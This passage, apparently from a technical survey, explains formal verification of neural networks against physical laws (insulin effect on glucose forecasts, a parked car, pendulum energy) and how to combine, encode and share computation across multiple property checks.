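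The check also does not test the timing of the effect. Insulin can take up to 90 minutes to start working and stays in the body for seven hours or more. The check tests each dose position separately, so a network could pass even if it responded more strongly to a dose from five minutes ago than to one from half an hour ago.

The check also doesn't restrict how the forecast depends on past glucose. In the recorded counterexample, glucose has just fallen to 43 mg/dL, yet M2 forecasts more than 180 mg/dL an hour later with either dose. Perhaps the network learned this from data on people who ate sugar when they saw a low reading. An algorithm that relied on this forecast would have little basis for holding back insulin, even if the sign of insulin's effect were corrected.

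The seven single checks only partly cover changes to several doses. They are enough if all seven doses stay between 0 and 0.1 units, because raising several doses amounts to raising them one after another. But if the history contains a bolus of 2 units and the pump delivers an extra 0.05 units five minutes later, none of the checks covers this increase, because the check on the smaller dose assumes that every other dose is at most 0.1 units. For M3, the signs of the weights guarantee the law for any combination of doses, including this one.

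### A parked car that drifts away

The glucose study builds on *Verifying Conformance of Neural Network Models* (Narasimhamurthy, Kushner and colleagues, 2019), which also examined a car model trained on real driving data. *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) reports that the network predicted that a parked car would move.

The parked-car property is much easier to refute than the insulin law because it covers very few inputs and concerns only one run at a time. The effect of violating it is clearer when the network simulates a longer period, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. If a network added 0.05 metres per second at every step, a parked car would be moving at 1 metre per second after twenty steps.

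Sridhar and colleagues plot such simulations for their car models, starting at rest and applying no controls for twenty steps. A network with ordinary training drifts away from its starting point, and so does one trained with penalties for breaking constraints. The models that stay in place have a wrapper that keeps their predictions close to a trusted car model. M3's rule about weights prevents violations after training, whereas a penalty only discourages them during training.

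### The energy of a learned pendulum

A pendulum with friction loses energy as it swings, so a network that predicts its motion should never predict an increase in energy. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, tested this property on networks that predict the pendulum's state 0.1 seconds ahead. The state consists of the pendulum's horizontal position w, its height h and its angular velocity ω. For a pendulum of mass m and length l, the energy is

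E = mgh + ½ml²ω²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The first term is potential energy and the second is kinetic energy. The property requires the energy of the predicted state to be no greater than the energy of the current one, so the margin is the current energy minus the predicted energy.

Unlike the margins in the glucose study, this margin contains squares of the network's inputs and outputs, which the linear methods from the previous section cannot handle directly. Qin and colleagues replace each square with simpler bounds. If x lies between a and b, its square is at most (a + b)x − ab, the straight line through the two ends of the curve. For x between 1 and 2, the line is 3x − 2, which gives 2.5 at x = 1.5, while the true square is 2.25. The largest error is (b − a)²/4, so halving the range reduces it to a quarter.

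Small input regions are easier to verify, but researchers also had to decide which inputs to include. Albarghouthi's textbook gives the pendulum property as an example and requires it to hold for every possible state. Qin and colleagues instead verified it in small boxes around test points, arguing that inputs close to real examples are probably reasonable. They therefore report the percentage of test points whose whole box satisfies the property, and the states between the boxes remain unchecked.

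The boxes also contain some impossible states. The networks receive the cosine and sine of the pendulum's angle as separate inputs, and each can vary on its own, but for a real pendulum their squares always add up to 1. Raising the values 0.6 and 0.8 by 0.06 each, for example, describes a pendulum 8 per cent too long. A violation at such a point would prevent a proof, even though the real pendulum could never reach that state.

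Qin and colleagues compared two small networks. Model B was trained only to make accurate predictions. Model A's training also penalised any increase in energy and any difference between the predicted energy and the true energy. B's single-step error on test data was smaller, at 0.054 compared with 0.072 for A. But when the boxes extended 0.06 in each direction from the test points, the verifier proved the energy property for 64.16 per cent of the points with A and 34.53 per cent with B.

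Both networks then ran for 200 steps from the same starting point. Model A followed the simulated pendulum much more closely and eventually came to rest hanging straight down, as it should, while Model B kept swinging. Model A was therefore better over 20 seconds despite being less accurate over one step. The energy check had ranked the two networks correctly, but the usual error measure had not.

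This comparison is encouraging, but it covers only two networks on one pendulum. Model A's training also included the true energy of each next state, so its advantage may not come from satisfying the energy law itself. Satisfying the law would not ensure good predictions either, because a network that always predicts a motionless pendulum hanging straight down would satisfy it.

The verifier is incomplete, so Qin and colleagues searched a grid of 239,000 points to estimate how often it had failed to prove a true property. For boxes that extended 0.02 in each direction, the grid search found no violation around 73.98 per cent of the test points, and the verifier proved the property for 70 per cent. At 0.06, the gap grew to 22.05 percentage points. The grid search could have missed violations between its points, so the true gaps may be smaller. The verifier was about ten times as fast as the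 grid search.

The paper says that this comparison used model A, but the figures are inconsistent. Adding 22.05 to model A's 64.16 per cent would mean that about 86 per cent of the larger boxes showed no violation, compared with only 74 per cent of the smaller boxes inside them. The percentage should not be higher for the larger boxes, because enlarging a box can only add violations. The figures would be consistent if the comparison had used model B.

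### What has changed in 2025 and 2026

The glucose networks of 2020 learned from patients' records and were checked against a law afterwards. More recent work on glucose builds physiology into the model from the start. *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) replaces the differential equations in a simulator with ten small networks, each of which receives only the quantities that affect the part of the body it represents. For example, one network predicts the change in the amount of insulin under the skin from only the current amount and the pump's delivery rate.

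This design addresses several weaknesses of the earlier networks. The model follows insulin from the skin to the blood and then to its effects on glucose, so it can represent the delay before insulin acts. It also receives carbohydrate intake as an input, so it doesn't have to attribute a rise in glucose after a meal to insulin. The training data for these ten networks came from 323,400 simulated days, in which boluses varied in size and some came up to 45 minutes late. This variation weakens the correlation between meals and insulin, which could have distorted what the 2020 networks learned.

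Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues report formally verifying that the model conforms to known glucose dynamics by checking whether each small network reproduces the behaviour of its part of the simulator. Eight of the ten networks have only two inputs, which makes them much easier to check than a network with fourteen.

A second network was then added to learn how each person differs from the general model. The resulting 394 personal models were realistic on average, with simulated glucose in the target range 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.4 per cent in the real data. However, a proof about the general model does not automatically cover the personal ones, so the insulin law would have to be proved for the two networks combined. For example, if extra insulin lowers the general forecast by 5 mg/dL but raises the personal correction by 8 mg/dL, the combined forecast rises by 3 mg/dL.

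A check on a network can now also form part of a larger proof. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes a drug delivery system that includes a neural network with five inputs. Its developers used Vehicle, a tool for stating and verifying properties of networks, to compare the network with a pharmacokinetic model, which describes how the body absorbs and removes a drug. The input region covers every patient who meets their definition of clinically viable. They also verified that the network's output is never negative. The network's design already guarantees this, but they stated the property so that they could use it in the rest of the proof, which is in Rocq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Vehicle's check does not cover some assumptions, including upper and lower approximations for two parameters of the pharmacokinetic model.

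For more complicated networks, researchers still often measure agreement with a law instead of proving it. In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) studied a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that predicts a radar signal from recordings of a person's movements. The Doppler law gives the signal's frequency shift as 2v/λ, where v is the person's speed towards or away from the radar and λ is the radar's wavelength. If the speed increases by 10 per cent, the shift should too. Neither quantity appeared explicitly in the training data, so the network could only have learned the relationship indirectly.

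Chen and colleagues raised and lowered this speed in the recorded movements, staying within the range the radar can measure, and compared the network's response with the law. They also found that half of the network's components accounted for 91 per cent of its agreement with the law. None of the verification studies above provides this kind of information about how a network produces its answers.

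But their score is much weaker evidence of conformance than a proof. It uses a limited number of altered recordings and combines the results in a way that lets errors cancel. Suppose two recordings have the same original frequency shift and the speed in both increases by 10 per cent. If the network raises the shift by 20 per cent in one and leaves it unchanged in the other, a verifier would report both as counterexamples, but the score would be the same as if both shifts had risen by exactly 10 per cent.

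## Combining several properties into one check

A learned model usually has to satisfy more than one property. The glucose networks had to pass at seven dose positions, and a car model should both stay parked without throttle and never speed up because of braking. An engineer can check each property separately or combine them into a single check. The two approaches give the same result if all the properties must hold, but may give different results if only one needs to hold at each input.

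### Why separate proofs add up

Take k properties over the same input region, with margins m₁ to mₖ. At any one input, all the properties hold exactly when the smallest of the k margins is non-negative. The specification therefore holds exactly when the smallest margin is non-negative at every input. Separate checks settle this because

minₓ min(m₁(x), …, mₖ(x)) = min(minₓ m₁(x), …, minₓ mₖ(x)).

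The two sides are equal because each gives the smallest entry in a table with a row for each input and a column for each property. The left-hand side takes the smallest entry in each row and then the smallest of those. The right-hand side does the same with columns.

For the example network, y = ReLU(g − i) + 0.4·ReLU(i − 0.5), consider three properties: y ≥ 0, y ≤ 1, and the insulin law that raising i by up to 0.1 does not raise y. Their margins are y, 1 − y, and the forecast at the smaller dose minus the forecast at the larger. Here are four inputs, with a step of 0.1 for the insulin law:

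| Input | Margin of y ≥ 0 | Margin of y ≤ 1 | Margin of the insulin law | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.9, i = 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| g = 1, i = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| g = 0.2, i = 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| g = 0.2, i = 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Over the whole region, the smallest margins of the three properties are 0, 0 and −0.04, so the combined answer is −0.04 and the specification fails.

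Goldberg, Güdemann and colleagues (2017) prove that the equivalence also holds for digital circuits in *Efficient Verification of Multi-Property Designs (The Benefit of Wrong Assumptions)*. Engineers sometimes write thousands of properties for one circuit. For a circuit, a counterexample is a sequence of states that ends in a violation.

### A layer that computes the smallest margin

Many verifiers expect a network with one output and a condition on its sign. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, bring any combination of linear conditions into this form by adding layers to the end of the network. For two margins a and b, the added part computes

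min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a).

If b is larger than a, the ReLU removes the excess and leaves a. Otherwise, the ReLU is zero and leaves b. With more margins, the layers compare them in pairs and then compare the winners, as in a knockout tournament. Twenty properties need nineteen comparisons. (In a strictly layered network, b also has to pass through the added layer, and Bunel and colleagues use an extra ReLU that is always active to carry it.)

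The verifier then searches for the smallest value of the new output. If this value is negative, the input that produces it violates at least one property. If it is positive, every property holds by at least that margin.

A simpler construction adds up the violations. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) uses −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b), which is zero when both margins are non-negative and negative otherwise. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, use the same idea with the signs reversed, and note that the number of extra neurons is usually negligible compared with the size of the network. One layer handles any number of properties this way, but the result contains less information. It is zero whether the properties hold narrowly or by a wide margin, and violations of 0.03 and 0.04 at the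 same input combine into −0.07.

Both constructions depend on how zero is treated. The properties y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 1 both hold, each with a smallest margin of exactly 0. Bunel and colleagues write the condition for a counterexample as "output at most zero". Taken literally, this would make g = 1, i = 0 a violation of y ≤ 1, although y = 1 is allowed. In their experiments, some versions of their MILP solver stopped at the first solution with a value of zero, and some of these solutions weren't real counterexamples because of rounding. On one set of collision-detection problems, only the version that kept minimising the output got every answer right.

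### Properties with different regions or different numbers of runs

The minimum layer requires every property to cover the same inputs. Suppose an engineer wants y ≤ 1 for all doses but the insulin law only for doses up to 0.5. The example network satisfies both properties, but a joint check over all doses would report the rise between 0.6 and 0.7, which the engineer meant to exclude. Limiting the check to doses up to 0.5 would leave y ≤ 1 untested for larger doses.

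The engineer can divide the region at 0.5 and check only y ≤ 1 in the upper part. Alternatively, the engineer can build the exemption into the margin by replacing m, the margin of the insulin law, with max(i + ε − 0.5, m), where i + ε is the larger dose. This new margin is non-negative whenever the larger dose exceeds 0.5, whatever the network outputs there.

This second method can fail badly when the region is very thin. The parked-car property covers only inputs with speed and throttle exactly zero, so every input with a positive speed or throttle should be exempt. The margin is max(speed, throttle, m). If the car cannot reverse, speed is never negative, so the margin is never negative either, and every network passes. This happens because the margin exempts a speed of zero, although the exemption was meant only for speeds strictly above zero. DNNV's *Property Reduction*, part of the documentation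 for a toolkit that translates properties for many verifiers, describes how to fix this by replacing a strict limit with the nearest number beyond it that the computer can represent.

Properties can also differ in how many runs of the network they involve. In the example, y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 1 each concern one run, while the insulin law compares two. A joint check has to use the composite network for all three properties, and can take the one-run margins from its first copy. This covers every input because ε may be zero. If the engineer had fixed ε at 0.1, the first copy would never receive a dose above 0.9, so y ≤ 1 would not be checked for those doses.

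For the glucose networks, combining the checks for all seven dose positions would be awkward. Each check raises a different dose, so a direct encoding needs the original network plus seven copies. For the basic network, that is 128 ReLUs, compared with 32 in each separate check. The input regions also differ between checks, because only the dose under test may exceed 0.1 units.

### Requirements joined by "or"

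Now consider a different requirement for the example network: at every input, y ≤ 0.2, or raising i by up to 0.1 does not raise y. (This is only an illustration and would make a poor medical rule.)

Both halves of the requirement fail when checked separately. At g = 1 and i = 0, the forecast y is 1, which is above 0.2. At g = 0.2 and i = 0.6, the extra insulin raises y from 0.04 to 0.08. However, neither input violates the whole requirement. At g = 1, extra insulin lowers y from 1 to 0.9, and at g = 0.2, the y of 0.04 is below 0.2.

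In fact, no input violates both halves:

- If g ≤ i, the first term of the network is zero, so y = 0.4·ReLU(i − 0.5), which is at most 0.2.
- If g ≥ i + ε, the extra insulin lowers the first term by ε and raises the second by at most 0.4ε, so y does not rise.
- If g lies between i and i + ε, the first term falls by g − i, so y can rise only if g − i is less than 0.4ε. Since i is at most 1 − ε, the second term is at most 0.4(0.5 − ε). Together they are less than 0.2.

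The margin of an "or" is the larger of the two margins at each input. Its smallest value here is 0, so the requirement holds. Checking the two halves separately gives minimum margins of −0.8 and −0.04. These minima don't determine whether the requirement holds, because another network could have both at the same input and violate the requirement there. If one half holds at every input, so does the whole requirement, but if each half fails at some input, the separate checks are inconclusive.

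Requirements of this kind are common in practice. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one for the aircraft networks: if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The aircraft takes the action with the lowest score, so at least one of the other four actions must score lower than "clear of conflict". A network might advise a left turn in some encounters and a right turn in others, with no single action scoring lower than "clear of conflict" in all of them. All four separate checks would then fail, even though the network satisfies the property.

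"If … then" requirements on outputs are also "or" requirements. DNNV's example is DroNet, a network that steers a small drone from camera images and estimates the probability of a collision. If that probability is at most 0.1, the steering angle must be within 5 degrees of straight ahead. Equivalently, the probability must exceed 0.1 or the angle must be within those 5 degrees. An engineer can't instead restrict the input region to images with a low collision probability, because only the network determines which images those are.

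A verifier looks for counterexamples, which reverses the roles of "and" and "or". A counterexample to "A or B" must violate both A and B, so one search with two constraints is enough. Checking "A and B" takes two searches, because a counterexample can violate either one. DNNV negates the property and rewrites the result as a list of alternatives, each of which becomes a separate problem. The DroNet property gives two problems and is false if either has a solution. Both require a low collision probability, one with an angle above 5 degrees and the other with an angle below −5 degrees.

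Such lists can become very long. A counterexample to "(A and B) or (C and D)" has to violate A or B, and also C or D, which gives four alternatives. Ten such pairs joined by "or" give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 alternatives. Bunel and colleagues' layers would need only nineteen comparisons, ten to find the smaller margin in each pair and nine to find the largest of the results. But they point out that this conversion doesn't make the underlying problem simpler. A verifier may still split on the added ReLUs and work through many of the same alternatives.

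### What a failed joint check reveals

Suppose a verifier runs the joint check on the three example properties and returns −0.04, with g = 0.2 and doses of 0.6 and 0.7. The negative value means that at least one property failed, but doesn't identify which. The three separate margins at this input are 0.04, 0.96 and −0.04, so the insulin law failed. Computing them takes almost no time if the engineer has kept their formulas.

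However, this identifies only the properties that fail at that input. Suppose the upper limit on y were 0.9 instead of 1. The smallest margin would then be −0.1, at g = 1 and i = 0, where the insulin law holds. The engineer might repair the upper limit, run the check again and only then discover the problem with insulin. Goldberg and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to remove the properties that the counterexample violates and repeat the joint check on the rest.

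The choice of units also affects which failure ranks first. If the engineer multiplies the insulin law's margin by ten, to express the change per unit of i, its minimum becomes −0.4 and replaces −0.1 as the lowest margin. Multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes whether the property holds. The most negative margin is therefore not necessarily the most serious failure, especially when the margins are in different units, such as milligrams per decilitre and metres per second.

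Separate checks identify every property that fails, but a long list of failures may come from only a few faults. Goldberg and colleagues used joint checks on a circuit with 33 properties and found that ten fail. Only two of these can fail before any other property has failed, so they are the natural place to start looking for the fault.

### Timeouts and partial results

When properties are checked separately, any proofs already completed are still available if time runs out. In the example, interval bounds are enough to prove y ≥ 0. Linear bounds give y ≤ 0.5 + 0.5g − 0.3i, which is at most 1, so they prove y ≤ 1. For the insulin law, they show only that the rise is at most 0.6, which is inconclusive. An engineer who stops there has proved two of the three properties, whereas a joint check stopped at the same point returns only "don't know".

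In a combined check, one difficult property can delay the result for many easy ones. Bunel and colleagues varied the margin by which a property held or failed, and found that verifiers took much longer when it was close to zero, whether the property was true or false. When all the properties are true, the joint margin is the smallest of the individual margins, so one property that barely holds can make the whole check slow.

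Goldberg and colleagues compared joint and separate checks on the first 100 properties of two circuit designs, each of which had more than 13,000. The joint check solved none of them in ten hours, whereas separate checks finished in under an hour and left three unsolved in one design and two in the other. The researchers suggest that properties which each depend on a few parts of a circuit may be easy to check alone but hard to check together, because the joint property depends on all those parts.

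The joint check did better on another design, solving 500 properties in 12 minutes, while separate checks took 54 minutes and left one unsolved. On eight more designs where every property was true, joint checks were slightly better overall.

Each separate check in these comparisons also used the assumption that all the other properties held at every earlier step of the circuit's operation. This is sound because, if any properties fail, some property has to fail first. On eight designs with failing properties, separate checks without this assumption solved no more properties than joint checks with the same solver. The assumption therefore seems to account for most of the separate checks' advantage on those designs.

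A single pass through a neural network has no earlier steps, so the method doesn't carry over directly. Assuming that the other properties hold at the same input would be unsound. For example, y ≤ 0.5 and 2y ≤ 1 are equivalent, so if each were checked assuming the other, both would pass even on a network that violates them. The circuit results are weak evidence about verification speed for networks, although the advantage of keeping partial results applies to any verifier.

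### How joining properties can loosen the bounds

The minimum layer gives the exact answer if the verifier handles it exactly, but approximate methods can lose precision at that layer. Interval bounds place the example network's output between 0 and 1.2. When the two properties are checked separately, these bounds give a margin of at least 0 for y ≥ 0 and at least −0.2 for y ≤ 1, so the smaller margin is at least −0.2.

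Passing the same intervals through the minimum layer gives a much looser bound. The layer computes (1 − y) − ReLU(1 − 2y). The first term is at least −0.2 and the ReLU is at most 1, so the lower bound is −1.2. As before, interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent even though both depend on y. Linear bounds preserve this dependence and recover −0.2 here.

Some linear methods also lose precision as the number of properties grows. Planet, an early verifier included in Bunel and colleagues' comparison, bounds the largest of several numbers from above by a sum with one term for each number. Reversing the signs gives a lower bound on the smallest margin. For twenty margins that each lie between 0 and 1, this formula alone gives a lower bound of −19, even though the separate ranges already prove all twenty properties.

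A verifier can avoid this loss by bounding each margin separately and comparing the bounds only at the end. Zhou and colleagues keep one linear bound for each of several output conditions and use all of them to shrink the region that still needs searching. The verifier must record which property each bound belongs to. If a bound proves y ≤ 1 for part of the region, the search for violations of y ≤ 1 can skip that part, but the search for violations of the insulin law can't. If the requirement joined the two properties with "or", both searches could skip that part, because y ≤ 1 alone would satisfy the requirement there.

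### Why confidence levels do not combine like proofs

Engineers who can't prove a property sometimes settle for a statistical guarantee, and in that case separate checks give a weaker guarantee than a combined one. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys one way to obtain such guarantees. An engineer draws K inputs at random, runs the network on each and records a score, such as the margin with its sign reversed. The engineer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. A new input from the same source scores no higher than this value with probability at least 1 − δ.

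For 99 per cent confidence, δ is 0.01. With 999 inputs, the limit is the 990th smallest score. With 99 inputs, it is the largest score, and with fewer than 99 the method gives no finite limit. The probability covers the random choice of both the original inputs and the new one. It applies to a randomly chosen new input and does not guarantee that the limit holds for every input in the region.

Suppose twenty properties each have a guarantee of 99 per cent. Each may fail with a probability of up to 1 per cent, and the failures may occur at different inputs. The union bound, a basic rule of probability, states that the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities:

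P(at least one property fails) ≤ 20 × 0.01 = 0.2.

The twenty results together therefore guarantee only 80 per cent. The true figure could be higher. It would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, if the failures were independent, and 99 per cent if they all occurred at the same inputs. The separate guarantees aren't enough to determine which case applies.

To guarantee 99 per cent for all twenty properties together by checking each one separately, the engineer would need 99.95 per cent for each, which takes at least 1,999 sampled inputs instead of 99. If the engineer instead computes all twenty margins for each sampled input and uses only the smallest as the score, 99 inputs are enough for a joint guarantee of 99 per cent. Proofs of separate properties can be combined without weakening the guarantee, because properties that each hold with certainty also hold together with certainty.

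### Writing the queries

Most verifiers accept problems in a common language called VNN-LIB, which the annual competition also uses. A VNN-LIB query is a list of constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. The verifier either finds an input that satisfies all of them or reports that there is none. To prove a property, an engineer therefore has to write constraints that describe a violation of it.

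Cordeiro and colleagues count this manual negation among the weaknesses of version 1.0. They also criticise the length of its specifications, since the robustness of an image classifier around one image takes one line to state in mathematics but a couple of thousand in VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 also allows only one network per query, so engineers must first merge the two copies of the network used in a monotonicity check into one file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that this prevents verifiers from sharing bounds between the copies, and that the merged file is not the one people deploy.

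Version 2.0 allows several networks in one query and has a keyword, `equal-to`, for declaring one network to be a copy of another. Apart from a line that states the version, the three example properties could look like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))

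(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0) (>= X[1] 0.0)))
(assert (and (== U[0] X[0]) (>= U[1] X[1])))
(assert (and (<= U[1] (+ X[1] 0.1)) (<= U[1] 1.0)))

(assert (or (< Y[0] 0.0) (> Y[0] 1.0) (> V[0] Y[0])))
```

X holds g and i for the first copy, and U holds g and the larger dose for the second. The next three assertions describe the input region, and the last one lists the three possible violations. The word `real` lets the verifier treat the network's arithmetic as exact, without rounding. A verifier could return g = 0.2 with doses of 0.6 and 0.7.

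Writing the three violations as separate assertions in one query would be a serious mistake, because all the assertions in a query have to hold at once and no output is both below 0 and above 1. The verifier would correctly report, for any network, that no input satisfies the query, and the engineer might take this as proof of all three properties. To check the properties separately, the engineer needs three queries, each with the same input region and one violation.

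The new version can also describe two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues wrote the rules of the language in Agda, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to ensure they were consistent. They expected the 2026 competition to include problems in the new version. Verifiers don't have to support all of it, and a verifier that handles only single networks can report this to the programs that call it.

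Vehicle, the tool behind the vancomycin proof in the previous section, lets the engineer write the property itself, with phrases such as "for all", and generates the queries from it. According to the documentation page *Verifying a specification*, Vehicle splits a property into as many queries as necessary, sends them to a verifier and uses the answers to determine whether the original property holds. An "and" inside a "for all" tends to increase the number of queries, because finding a counterexample to "A and B" requires two searches, one for a violation of A and one for a violation of B. Vehicle also stores the results with digital fingerprints of the network files, so an engineer can later check that the network hasn't changed instead of repeating hours of verification.

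Splitting also lets an engineer combine "for all" with "there exists". They might require that y never exceeds 1 and that some input gives a y of at least 0.9, which rules out a network that always outputs zero. A minimum layer can't express this, because it would require y to be at least 0.9 at every input. Vehicle can treat the two parts as separate problems and combine the answers. The example network passes both, since y is 1 at g = 1 and i = 0.

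But Vehicle can't split a requirement that nests "for every" and "there is", such as "for every value from 0 to 1, there is an input that produces it". A separate search for each value would never end. According to its documentation, Vehicle also doesn't support properties that multiply input variables together, such as the pendulum's energy law. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express such products, but the engineer still has to find a verifier that accepts them.

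## When checks can share computation

Splitting a specification into separate queries can mean repeating work. The verifier starts each query by working out which values the hidden neurons can take. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) points out that current verifiers usually discard learned information when a query ends.

How much computation a verifier could reuse depends on what changes between queries. Queries may test different output conditions on the same input region, such as y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 1. They may also test one condition on different regions, as when Kushner and colleagues checked the insulin law on 10,800 recorded glucose histories. Checking a hyperproperty such as the insulin law also requires extra copies of the network, which have a lot in common.

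### Many properties over one input region

The reachable set is the set of all outputs the network can give on an input region. It doesn't depend on any property, so a verifier can compute it once and compare it with any number of output conditions. For the example network, y = ReLU(g − i) + 0.4·ReLU(i − 0.5), we can find it by going through the four combinations of active and inactive ReLUs:

| ReLU(g − i) | ReLU(i − 0.5) | Formula for y | Range of y |
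|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | g − 0.6i − 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Active | Inactive | g − i | 0 to 1 |
| Inactive | Active | 0.4i − 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

The reachable set is therefore the interval from 0 to 1, so y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 1 are true and y ≤ 0.9 is false. All three properties can be checked against this interval without analyzing the network again.

*Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) computes the reachable set of a network with three inputs, two outputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons. The 49 ReLUs have about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ combinations of active and inactive, but the reachable set consists of only 1,250 polyhedra (shapes with flat sides). The paper compares the same set with two unsafe regions and finds that the network can't produce outputs in the first, which doesn't touch the set,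 but can in the second, which overlaps it.

For larger networks, the exact reachable set is extremely difficult to compute. *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2017) instead computes a set that contains it and may be larger. Such a set can prove a property but not refute one. For the example network, the interval bounds of 0 and 1.2 prove y ≤ 1.5 but leave y ≤ 1 undecided.

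A set of outputs also doesn't record which input produced which output. Suppose the engineer adds the property that the forecast never exceeds the past reading, y ≤ g. Both numbers range from 0 to 1, so their ranges alone don't show whether the property holds. The engineer can check it with the formulas in the table, which still contain g and i. When only the second ReLU is active, y = 0.4i − 0.2. At g = 0 and i = 1, this gives y = 0.2, which violates the property.

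### Reusing the list of activation patterns

Böing, Howar and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, build such a list for larger networks. They translate the network into a program in which every ReLU is an "if" statement, so each combination of active and inactive ReLUs becomes one path through the program. Many paths are impossible. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) can never both be positive. The method lists the feasible paths, then checks a property on each one, where the network is linear and the check is easy. The same list works for every property over the same input region.

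A network with 19 ReLUs has 524,288 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, and listing them all before testing which were feasible was impractical. Discarding impossible combinations after each layer worked best. For a network with 38 ReLUs, Böing and colleagues needed 15 hours to list the feasible combinations, then 5 minutes and 25 seconds to check one simple property. Without the list, MathSAT, a solver for linear arithmetic, checked the same property in 43 minutes, while another solver, Z3, took more than five days.

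If MathSAT is available, the list is therefore not worth computing for one property. It would save about 37.5 minutes on each further property, so it would take 24 properties to recover the 15 hours, assuming the others took as long as the one tested. The implementation was unoptimised, so a better one might recover the time after fewer properties.

### Sharing bounds on the hidden neurons

Bound propagation offers a kind of reuse that takes less computation. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes Luna, a program that implements CROWN and α-CROWN, the linear methods from the second section. Luna appends the output conditions to the network as one more affine layer. For example, the condition y₁ ≤ y₂ becomes a row that computes y₁ − y₂.

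With CROWN, this extra layer affects only the final calculation. Before that, Luna bounds the input of each hidden neuron individually, and these ranges don't depend on the output conditions. In a network with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, interval arithmetic gives exact ranges for the first layer, so up to 1,200 neurons in the other six may need linear bounds. A verifier can calculate these bounds once, and each additional property then adds only one row to the final calculation.

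The drawback of sharing is that bounds aimed at one property can be tighter than general-purpose ones. Consider two properties of the example network, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ g − i. Both are true, because neither ReLU is ever negative and ReLU(g − i) is never less than g − i. To prove them, a linear method replaces ReLU(g − i) with a lower line λ(g − i), where λ is any slope from 0 to 1, and ReLU(i − 0.5) with zero. The lower bounds on the two margins depend on the slope:

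| Slope λ | Margin of y ≥ 0 | Margin of y ≥ g − i |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |

A slope of 0 proves the first property and a slope of 1 proves the second, but no single slope proves both, and a slope between 0 and 1 proves neither.

α-CROWN avoids this problem by tuning the slopes separately for each bound. In deeper networks, however, the slopes also affect the ranges of the hidden neurons. LeCates and Wu note that the tuning may even loosen a hidden range if this improves the output bound, so Luna keeps the tightest range found so far. Ranges tuned for one property are still valid for another, because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a true bound, but they may be looser than ranges tuned for the second property. A reasonable compromise is to share the untuned ranges and then tune a copy of them for each property that remains unproved.

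### How hardware verifiers share work

Sharing matters even more for digital circuits, because engineers check so many properties on each one. Dureja and Rozier (2019), in *Scalable Verification of Designs with Multiple Properties*, summarise three ways to do it:

- **Logical dependencies.** If one property implies another, proving the first settles both. For a set of aircraft wheel-brake designs with 220 properties, finding such links took a few minutes. The verifier then had to check fewer than 10 per cent of the properties for each design.
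- **Stored information.** A tool called FuseIC3 keeps its approximation of the states a circuit can reach and adjusts it for the next property. This was on average 4.39 times as fast as starting again.
- **Grouping.** Checking properties together when they depend on nearly the same parts of the circuit gave an average speed-up of 4.8 times.

Logical dependencies work the same way for neural networks. For example, a proof that y ≤ 0.9 also proves that y ≤ 1. Grouping is probably less useful, because every output of a fully connected network depends on every hidden neuron. Grouping might help with a model such as the digital twin of Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues, which consists of ten small networks with different inputs.

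### One property over many regions

Anything a verifier proves about a network on one region also holds on every smaller region inside it. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) constructs a smaller network to verify in place of the original on a given input region. For the same reason, the reduced network can be reused on every subset of that region. This suits branch and bound, which repeatedly splits a region into smaller ones.

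Elsaleh and colleagues reuse conflicts, which are combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that a search has ruled out. Suppose a verifier searches the example network for an output above 0.9. It can rule out every case in which ReLU(g − i) is inactive, because y is then at most 0.2. This conflict remains valid in a later search if the new input region lies inside the old one and the new set of forbidden outputs lies inside the old set. The verifier can therefore reuse it when searching for outputs above 1, but not for outputs above 0.1.

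The condition on outputs limits this method when the properties differ. The outputs that violate y ≥ 0 and those that violate y ≤ 1 don't overlap, so neither search can safely reuse the other's conflicts. If one set of violating outputs lies inside the other, proving the stricter property also proves the weaker one. Conflicts are then useful only if the stricter property fails or the verifier runs out of time on it.

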